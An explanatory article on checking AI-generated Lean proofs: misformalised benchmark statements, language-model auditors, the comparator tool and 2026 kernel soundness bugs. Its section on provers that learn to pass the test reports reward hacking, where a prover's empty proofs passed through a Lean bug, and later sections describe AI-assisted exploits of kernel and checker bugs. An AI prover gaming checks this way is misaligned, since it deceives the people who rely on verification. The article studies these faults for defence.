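These counts are not error rates. The short FormalMath is a subset of the full one, and two of the miniF2F versions divide the same statements differently into training and test problems, so each contributes the same 74 findings. One statement can also trigger several checkers. The largest categories are possible divisions by zero (1,518) and natural-number subtractions (796), and most of these findings are warnings that nobody has checked.

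Half of the proven findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. Such an axiom doesn't belong in a benchmark, because a prover could cite it instead of proving anything, but it may still be true. The paper's example of an "unsound" axiom, that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, is true, as multiplying both sides by 1 + a shows. Each of these findings proves only that the file declares an axiom, so we can't tell from it whether the statement matches its source.

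The checkers also miss faults. A dropped question leaves a perfectly ordinary statement, with no risky pattern for a program to match.

### A word with period zero

An earlier version of CombiBench contained a theorem that nobody could ever apply. The original problem, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite word W made of the letters a and b. The word repeats, and its shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer. To express "shortest", the Lean version stated that no smaller number is a period:

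```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The smaller numbers include 0. In Lean a number p is a period of W if shifting the word by p places leaves it unchanged, and shifting by 0 places always does. A contradiction follows in three steps:

1. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so it is greater than 0.
2. By the hypothesis, 0 is therefore not a period of W.
3. But W shifted by 0 places is W, so 0 is a period.

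Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof in which a model did this and then derived the conclusion from the contradiction, without using any facts about words. Requiring 0 < N' < N repairs the statement. To find the fault, a program has to try substituting 0 in the hypothesis, which simple arithmetic tactics may not do. They recommend careful human review or attempts to prove the theorem before release.

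### Language models as auditors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to look for faults that static checkers miss. They showed the models a problem in prose and in Lean and asked whether it contained a particular type of error. With six types of error and 92 problems, there were 552 yes-or-no questions. The researchers chose problems with known labels, from sources such as bug reports and corrected editions, so the set does not show how common errors are.

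GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.87 and 0.30. F1 scores varied widely by type of error:

| Type of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Specification | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Quantifiers and indexing | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong domain | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Faulty source problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |
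| Formalisation | 0.18 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2's figures imply about 320 flags for 77 real errors, so a human reviewer would have to read about four flags to find one error. With more than three flags per problem, the reviewer might as well review every problem from scratch. Reviewers who see many false flags may also start to dismiss correct ones.

The marking scheme probably understates how well the models detect errors. The models were told to answer "no" if a statement had an error of a different type, so one that noticed a truncated subtraction but reported it under the wrong type would have been counted as raising a false alarm, even though the report would have been useful to a reviewer. The types are also hard to tell apart. For example, the paper's prompts classify natural-number subtraction as a wrong domain but natural-number division as a wrong definition.

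Precision depends on how many errors there are to find. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give the formula. If a share e of statements is wrong, and a checker misses a share m of the wrong ones and flags a share f of the right ones, then

share of flags that are real = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a checker misses 10% of wrong statements (m) and flags 10% of correct ones (f), 79% of its flags are correct when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. GPT-5.2's results in the 92-problem audit correspond to an m of 9% and an f of about 52%. If only 1% of its questions had concerned a real error, fewer than 2% of its flags would have been correct.

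The same effect appears as translators improve. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 tools for writing Lean, 87.2% of its translations of 227 textbook statements compiled, but only 57.7% also satisfied two language-model judges. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. GPT-5.2 then judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 of them. A review by other models classed only four of these as translation errors. That review misses about one error in six, and Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage, so it was partly checking its own translations. Even so, most of the rejections were probably unjustified.

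Models did better when Ammanamanchi and colleagues used them only to filter the static checkers' warnings. The researchers gave the model one expression and one condition, and asked whether the theorem guarantees the condition. Of 55 warnings they had labelled by hand, 42 were real. GPT-5.2 kept 35 of the real warnings and 3 of the 13 false ones, for a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.83.

Part of the improvement comes from the easier starting point, since 76% of the warnings were real before any filtering, compared with about 15% of the questions in the audit. At the audit's rate, the filter's precision would have been about 0.39, which is still better than 0.24, but this estimate rests on only 13 false warnings. The filter also discarded real problems. GPT-5.2 rejected seven real warnings among the 55 labelled ones, which came from ProverBench, yet the paper states that every known real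 problem survived when the filter cut ProverBench's warnings from 427 to 277.

### What defects do to test scores

An unprovable benchmark problem lowers every prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements with proven defects by hand. Small versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover had solved none of the originals, which had no proofs, but solved three and two of the repaired statements, respectively. Twenty selected problems are not enough to show how much repairs would change the score on a whole benchmark.

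Provers score higher when a formal statement is weaker than the problem it represents. One miniF2F problem defines an operation on positive integers by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and requires a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. One edition leaves out the operation, so the prover only has to confirm that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Provers also scored lower on the corrected edition of ProofNet than on the original, though the paper gives no figures.

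The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in *Formal Conjectures*, four had no proof, three were weaker than intended, and seven had changed slightly but were at least as hard as the originals.

### Provers that expose bad statements

An unexpectedly easy proof can be a sign that the formal statement is wrong. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. The problem concerns sets of whole-number bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether, for every such set, each sufficiently large integer is a sum of one number per base, where each number has only the digits 0 and 1 in its base. For example, 20 = 12 + 1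 + 7, where 12 is 110 in base 3, 1 is 1 in base 4, and 7 is 10 in base 7.

Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean forum whether this was a big deal. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, replied that the problem has two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now includes both versions. In the harder version, each number in the sum must also be divisible by a fixed power of its base, which rules out the 1 in the example above. The bases must have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Aristotle's proof apparently has no bearing on this version.

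Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalisation that went undetected until the AI found a trivial proof. Bloom's account is different, and he knows the sources. Erdős did publish the easier version, in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, so the Lean statement matched a real source. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have meant the harder version, from a joint paper of 1996, and written it down wrongly. A check of the Lean code against the 1997 text would have found nothing amiss on this point. (The Lean version did at first have an unintended extra hypothesis, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.)

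Repeated failure to prove a statement can also be a sign that the statement is defective. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI working on them. The AI kept leaving the placeholder "sorry" in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites. A person eventually found the faults by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking the statement whenever a "sorry" persists.

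Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and the results that people inspect mainly reveal faulty statements. Finding these faults lets people correct errors that could otherwise spread. Of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems, 50 already had a formal version in *Formal Conjectures*.

### Audits of research mathematics

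The 50 statements that Browning and colleagues wrote are the main results of papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The work took ten months, and the team included experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics. After reviewing the files themselves, they had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra compare each file with its paper. They let the models run Lean and encouraged them in the prompt to test special cases and look for easy proofs and disproofs.

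In 32 cases the models found nothing significant, and in 11 they found mistakes in the Lean version. In the other seven, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as printed, usually for a trivial reason. For example, one theorem bounds a quantity by a multiple of log ℓ. If ℓ = 1 the bound is 0, but the quantity is positive, so the theorem needs ℓ ≥ 2. Browning and colleagues corrected all the mistakes before release and know of no others. The audit shows that newer models can find errors that experts overlook. Browning and colleagues do not report how many false alarms they had to read, so it is unclear how much work using the models takes.

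Most faults in *Formal Conjectures* also arose in translation. Of the 291 faults that contributors had fixed, 140 misrepresented the source, for instance by omitting a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier, 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats types and operations, and 16 were errors in the source. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes in the same collection by 2 October 2026, so the total depends on the date and on what counts as a fix.

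Researchers score these audits against human judgements, which are also sometimes wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the source claims that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but lacks the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In *Fyan* (2026), an audit rejected 39 statements that were labelled consistent with their prose in a benchmark of 300. When the researchers rechecked the labels by a stricter standard, they found that 29 of the 39 rejections were justified.

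### Testing definitions by changing them

A faulty definition can make every statement that uses it wrong. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial as having odd coefficients if its coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every natural number i. Beyond the polynomial's degree, all these coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the degree. Contributors now write short test lemmas for new definitions, and a lemma stating that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed this fault. The collection has 2,144 such tests.

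Tests can be too weak. Software engineers measure this with mutation testing, in which they make a small change to a program and see whether any test fails. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Lean statements. Its tool can drop a hypothesis, change a number or strengthen a conclusion. It then reruns the original proof, tries nine automatic provers and searches for a counterexample.

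Their example is a function, clamp, that moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. It can be defined in two ways:

- max(lo, min(hi, x))
- min(hi, max(lo, x))

The definitions agree when lo ≤ hi, but not otherwise. For lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. Two of the theorems in the file state that the result is at most hi and at least lo, and both assume lo ≤ hi. All the proofs still compile if someone replaces the first definition with the second, so the theorems hold for both.

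The two definitions do differ without the assumption. Under the first, "at least lo" remains true and "at most hi" fails, for example at lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1. Under the second, the reverse is true.

Che and colleagues tested the method on 1,527 statements with known labels. They searched for a counterexample to each statement and for a contradiction in its hypotheses, and they dropped each hypothesis in turn to check whether it was needed. The searches for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, and 45 of these flags matched the labels. The other two statements are false for n = 0, so their labels may be wrong. Including unnecessary hypotheses raised the total to 85 flags, 75 of them correct.

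The tool's precision was therefore between 0.88 and 0.96, but its recall was only 5% to 8%. A language-model judge found 87% of the unfaithful statements. Its precision was about 0.9 on textbook exercises but only 0.51 on graduate-level statements, where 40 of its 78 flags were correct. Adding the tool's evidence to the judge's prompt did not improve the judge's accuracy, because the judge already caught most of what the tool could find. A reviewer can confirm the tool's flags quickly, since each comes with a specific counterexample or a proof. Most of the faults the tool missed were in statements that are true and consistent but about the wrong thing, and no change to the Lean code alone can reveal those faults.

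## What must still be checked when a proof assistant accepts a proof?

Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem, and it can compile a proof that has a hole in it. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to answer before trusting a theorem because "Lean checked it":

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in prose?
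2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Question 1 needs a reader who understands the mathematics. Programs can answer questions 2 and 3, and they can provide evidence on question 4.

How strict the checks must be depends on who wrote the code. The Lean Language Reference separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone, because a model trained to get proofs accepted may do things an honest author never would.

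### A misstated Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The post gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Excluding the case where all three numbers are 0 would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement needs the hypotheses that a and b are positive.

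Lean compiles the definition anyway, because a definition only names a proposition without asserting that it is true. But nobody can prove this version, so the mistake could not lead to an accepted proof. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. If the author had required a and b to be positive but mistakenly added the hypothesis c < a, the theorem would be true and very easy to prove, since cⁿ would be smaller than aⁿ. Lean would accept a short proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's.

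### OpenAI's 722 papers

A correct formal statement can also express a different theorem from the one the paper announces. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased internal model wrote them. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

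The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are less likely to contain errors. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so the mistake was likely to be in one of those anyway. Three in 722 is also not an error rate, because nobody could have refereed all the papers in a day.

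The Xena Project post puts the share of papers with Lean code at around 45%, or about 325 of 722, but later refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40% of 722. The two figures may count different things, because several papers can depend on one theorem.

For about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and the post's author has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open in commutative algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The post's author calls the corollary an impressive achievement, but proving it in Lean does not check the paper's proof of the full conjecture.

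For many of the other papers, nobody has yet worked through all four questions. The author expects the code to pass and says anyone can test it. Even a perfect match between the statements would not establish that the paper's own argument is sound, as the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof showed.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to calling such problems solved on the day of release. Friedman borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish a claim, and a sceptic, who resists until forced to agree. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards believing them as basically an appeal to authority, and does not claim to know they are true without having studied them.

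Friedman's argument is mainly about understanding, but it also bears on correctness. Only a human sceptic will object if a proof uses an unintended definition or establishes a corollary instead of the main theorem.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

Anyone who knows Lean can read the misstated Fermat theorem in a minute. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the theorem's meaning.

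The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The Lean statement is five lines long, but the file that contains it imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. One writer who discussed the proof in a post has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

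A proof can be evidence that its theorem was stated correctly, because a wrong definition often makes a theorem false. Suppose the theorem takes its usual form, that every finite simple group is on the list, and the library defines one sporadic group incorrectly. The real group is then missing from the list, so the theorem is false and has no proof. A valid proof therefore shows that the list is complete, but not that everything on it belongs there. If one definition were so broad that it covered hundreds of groups, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove. Test lemmas could catch some of these errors, for instance by confirming that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements.

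The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, lacks even this evidence because nobody has proved it. A proposed Lean statement of the conjecture for *Formal Conjectures* relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which doesn't yet have some of the concepts involved, such as the cycle class map, which connects the geometric objects in the conjecture with the algebraic ones. If a model submits a Lean proof of this statement, people will need to check that those lines are right before they know what the model has proved.

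| Result | What stands behind the statement, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | nothing, since a few lines of Lean can state it |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (no proof yet) | over 10,000 lines |

The length of a proof doesn't affect how hard its statement is to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer than the code for the Hodge conjecture, but the theorem's statement is much easier to check.

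### Compiling 13 million lines

Anthropic asked the Xena Project post's author to look at the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long, about five times the length of Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines according to Hales. The author ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete a computer's files. The computer soon ran out of memory. The author told Anthropic that he or she could not give a verdict until the code compiled. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

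Few mathematicians have a machine like that, so most readers of the largest proofs have to trust someone else's report that the code compiles. Shorter code would help, and Hales notes that the company Math Inc. cut its formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But Jared Lichtman, who launched a project in September 2026 to translate all known mathematics into formal code, asks people to imagine the next trillion lines.

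Lean runs parts of a file as a program while compiling it, and the Lean Language Reference warns that code from a determined attacker can compromise the whole system. No later check on a compromised machine can be trusted, so the sandbox matters for the reliability of those checks as well as the safety of the user's files.

Lean's editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem once Lean has accepted it. The tick means only that the theorem's own proof has no gaps. It appears even if that proof uses a result that contains the placeholder "sorry".

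### Listing the axioms

Lean can trace everything that a theorem depends on. In this example, the first theorem is the false claim about all natural numbers from the made-up argument, with a placeholder instead of a proof:

```
theorem helper (n : ℕ) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 + n := sorry

theorem one_case : 4 ∣ 1 ^ 2 + 1 := helper 1

#print axioms one_case
```

The second theorem, `one_case`, is the claim that 4 divides 2. Its own proof is complete because it correctly applies `helper` to the number 1. Lean treats a placeholder as an axiom called `sorryAx`, however, and the command in the last line traces `one_case` back to `helper` and reports that axiom. Searching the file for the word "sorry" would work here, but would miss a placeholder in an imported file and wrongly flag the word in a comment.

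The Lean Language Reference explains how to read the list:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | Lean's three standard axioms, which are harmless |
| `sorryAx` | the theorem, or something it depends on, is incomplete |
| a name containing `_native` | the proof trusts the result of running compiled code |
| anything else | someone declared an extra axiom, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom |

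Compiled code can do the long calculations in a proof much faster than the kernel can, but the user then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in this part of Lean have led to proofs of `False`, and recommend that tests of AI provers forbid the method or restrict it carefully. Independent checkers can't verify proofs that rely on compiled code, because they have no access to the compiler.

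An extra axiom can be legitimate, as when someone openly assumes the Riemann hypothesis and proves what follows from it. Readers can then see from the list of axioms that the theorem is conditional, which they might otherwise miss.

### Provers that learn to pass the test

Developers train many AI provers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each proof it writes that passes a test. If the test is lax, training also rewards files that pass without proving anything and makes the model more likely to write them, which researchers call reward hacking.

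Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured the effect in a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. The model either wrote independent proofs or worked under a search program that breaks a problem into smaller goals and concentrates on the promising ones. The usual test counted a problem as solved if a proof compiled and contained no visible placeholder. Vamshi and Yang then listed the axioms of every proof that passed and rejected any proof that depended on `sorryAx`.

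| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved by the usual test | Solved after the axiom check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The check reversed the ranking of two provers. With search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve 44 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 36. After the check, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's count fell to 25, while Goedel-Prover-V2's stayed at 36. The ranking also reversed with search and 32 attempts.

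Search produced more empty proofs, but the share was about the same as for independent proofs at 128 attempts. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the empty proofs to the search method. They suggest that search may only increase the number of accepted proofs, both real and empty, from a model that already produces empty ones. In the output of Goedel-Prover-V2 and a third model, Kimina-Prover, they found no accepted proof that depended on a placeholder. They also found none from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the three other benchmarks they used, so the percentages in the table can't be generalised to all provers.

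These proofs passed because a bug in Lean sometimes suppressed the warning about a placeholder. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the bug had earlier affected at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers. Lean's developers had fixed it by version 4.20.0, but Vamshi and Yang used version 4.15.0. Researchers often keep an old version, with its bugs, because their problems no longer compile in newer ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise them to use corrected versions, list the axioms, and apply the strictest available check during training as well as in the final test.

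*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report by Meituan's LongCat team on its own prover, describes such a defence. A program turns the original statement and the submitted code into syntax trees, which show how the parts of an expression fit together. It then compares the trees and rejects any submission that alters the theorem. The team also looks for axioms the model made up and for other signs that the code was written to make Lean accept an invalid proof.

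Strict checks take time, and training may require a very large number of them. The AI company Axiom offers a fast checking service. Its documentation, Axiom Math's *verify proof*, acknowledges that the service relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly. A sufficiently inventive adversary could exploit this. Axiom does not expect to change this and refers people checking untrusted code to slower tools.

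### Fixing the statement before reading the proof

Listing the axioms is reliable only if Lean still works normally. But because Lean is programmable, a file can define notation that changes the meaning of a familiar formula, and it can run code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it.

A tool called lean4checker protects against theorems that skipped the kernel when Lean compiled the project. It reads the theorems and proofs that Lean stored during compilation and runs them through the kernel. The tool assumes that the stored files have the correct format, so it can't be relied on against an attacker who has tampered with them.

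In May 2025 Jason Rute asked on the Lean community's forum for something stricter. The request, in the Zulip Chat Archive, was for a checker that compares a proof with a reference statement and a list of permitted axioms. Rute was willing for it to reject a few valid proofs as long as it never accepted an invalid one. Lean now has a tool, comparator, that makes this comparison:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file. It contains the theorem's statement, with "sorry" where the proof should go.
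2. The prover, human or AI, submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The proof can use other results, including a whole library that the prover has written.
3. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the result in a plain format.
4. Outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere, it checks that the two statements match exactly, along with every definition they use. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it.

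According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a settings file names the two files, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms.

Comparator works on statements after Lean has interpreted them, whereas syntax trees show only how the code is written. Two identical lines can have different meanings if one file redefines a symbol, and comparator would detect the difference. The prover also has no reason to adjust a theorem until a proof works, because it does not control the challenge file.

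The Lean Language Reference presents the checks as a series in which each adds to the ones before it:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling without warnings | detects gaps in the theorem's own proof | the imported files, including their axioms |
| Listing the axioms | detects gaps anywhere in the proof's dependencies, and extra axioms | that nobody has bypassed the kernel |
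| lean4checker | detects theorems that skipped the kernel | that nobody has tampered with the stored files or the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator, with several kernels | detects deliberate deception, and bugs that affect only some of the kernels | the challenge file, the sandbox, comparator itself and Lean's logic |

Comparator seems to cover the fault that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited, at least in the proofs that Vamshi and Yang rejected, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that it does. All of those proofs depended on `sorryAx`, and comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom not on the permitted list.

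Readers benefit mainly by having much less to read. To trust the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they need to read a challenge file of a few lines and can leave the other 13 million lines to the software. For the classification of finite simple groups, they would still have to read about 5,600 lines, because the challenge file has to include or import all the definitions.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge, the formal statement that a proof must match, is the right one. For example, the Lean statement of Corollary 5.4 from OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder named "ComparatorChallenges". A proof could match that file and pass every check while the full conjecture remained unchecked.

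Comparator also does not check the quality of the code. The Lean project's leaderboard for AI formalisation uses it to decide which solutions to accept, and the organisers say they are not trying to measure whether the code is readable or reusable. This is reasonable for a competition, but a mathematician who wants to learn from a proof or build on it needs those qualities too.

### Asking other kernels

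A bug in the official kernel could let a false theorem through, so question 4 calls for a second check. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced the command `lake check` in October. The command exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, and with the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four additional kernels. A false theorem would then pass only if a bug affected all of them. This is unlikely but possible, since *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false proof that both the official kernel and an independent one accepted.

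### The four questions applied to 26 files

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of its own proofs, which covered all four questions. AI models write the site, which had published 26 Lean files and described them as machine-checked. AI agents also did the audit, so it was not independent.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match the page? | 13 descriptions claimed more than the files prove, and the agents listed 20 other possible mismatches |
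| Does the code compile? | 24 of 26 files compiled in the newest version of Lean |
| Does it prove the statement from the stated axioms? | 8 theorems used a standard axiom that the site had said they did not need |
| Do other kernels agree? | every kernel accepted all 26 files after repairs to the code |

The two files failed to compile because Lean had changed, not because they were wrong. The site's instructions gave the Lean version for only one of its files. A proof that no longer compiles may therefore just need an older version of Lean, so authors should record the version they used.

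The eight theorems had not changed either. A separate one-line theorem on the site shows the cause. It converts a computed test of whether a number is even into the corresponding mathematical statement. Under Lean 4.35.0 its proof used two standard axioms, but under version 4.36.0 the proof used different library results and added `Classical.choice`. The eight theorems gained the axiom in the same way. Most mathematicians readily accept this axiom, so the theorems are as reliable as before. The change matters only because the site had told readers that the proofs avoided it.

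The agents also found that the output of `lake check` can be misleading. The command lists the axioms used by everything it exported, including Lean's own basic library, so it printed all three standard axioms even for a test project whose only theorem used none. To find out which axioms a particular theorem depends on, the user has to run `#print axioms` on that theorem.

In most of the 20 possible mismatches that the agents left for later, a file proved something exact about its own definition, but the page described the result as if it were about the real thing that the definition was meant to represent. The descriptions were wrong more often than the code, even though the files were small and had no imports, which made their statements unusually easy to read.

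## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Proof assistants can have bugs, like any other program. A soundness bug in Lean's kernel can make it accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. In 2026 people found several such bugs in Lean, mostly with AI help. The exploits used code that no ordinary proof would contain. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, wrote in March that AI had also helped to find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant.

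### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no placeholders. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

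*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the official kernel's bug was a missing type check for some inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the number after another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by generating a helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that its elements never used, the helper type left that parameter out, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. An expression of the wrong type there could lead to a proof of `False`.

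Lean's front end, which processes ordinary code, would have caught the bad expression. The disproof bypassed the front end through metaprogramming, in which code builds a definition and passes it directly to the kernel.

nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped. But the old copy had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract a component from a structure, because it didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept exactly where the official kernel wasn't looking. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

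Two checkers protect less against an attacker than against accidental errors. If each independently had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a given false proof, both would accept it one time in a million. But an attacker can search for a bug in each checker and combine the two bugs in one proof. This bug made combining them easy, because the official kernel ignored whatever was in the unchecked position.

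The bug could also be exploited through comparator, the strict tool that compares a proof with a trusted statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Comparator's public website now runs nanoda alongside the official kernel by default, and its operators check for nanoda updates daily.

### The other kernel bugs of July and August

With the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin had found a different bug, which the developers fixed on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down its importance because an attacker needed to run code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways.

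After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It found six more, not all of which threatened soundness, and OpenAI's internal models found others later in August. The table lists the definite soundness problems from release notes that include the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

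| Release | Fault | Affects comparator with only the official kernel? | Does nanoda reject the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | a definition could contain a variable that nothing had introduced | no | not stated |
| 28 July | the missing type check behind the Collatz disproof | yes | yes, but not the old copy |
| 10 August | the kernel failed to recognise some ways of writing the level that propositions belong to | yes | yes |
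| 10 August | an author's names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | no | yes |
| 10 August | a fault in Lean's module system | no | yes |
| 21 August | an equality test could give different answers depending on earlier questions | not stated | yes |
| 21 August | the kernel could misjudge whether something was a proposition | not stated | no |

The equality bug came from the way the kernel stored earlier results to save time. Lean's test of whether two expressions are equal by definition is deliberately incomplete, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel stored its positive results in groups, so once it had confirmed the first two equalities, it would also confirm the third, which it would have rejected if it had checked that one first. An OpenAI agent used this to build an inductive type whose computation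 rules disagreed with its type, and derived `False` in two different ways. The kernel now stores the result for each pair separately.

nanoda shared the last bug in the table. The kernel has to know which expressions are propositions because it treats all proofs of one proposition as equal. For example, one proof that an even number exists might use 2 and another might use 4. If Lean let anyone extract the number from a proof, then 2 would equal 4, so the kernel has a guard against this. For certain malformed expressions, the test that triggers the guard answered "not a proposition" when it should have reported an error. The kernel then skipped the guard. The first fix missed a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel's code, and the developers had to repair that too.

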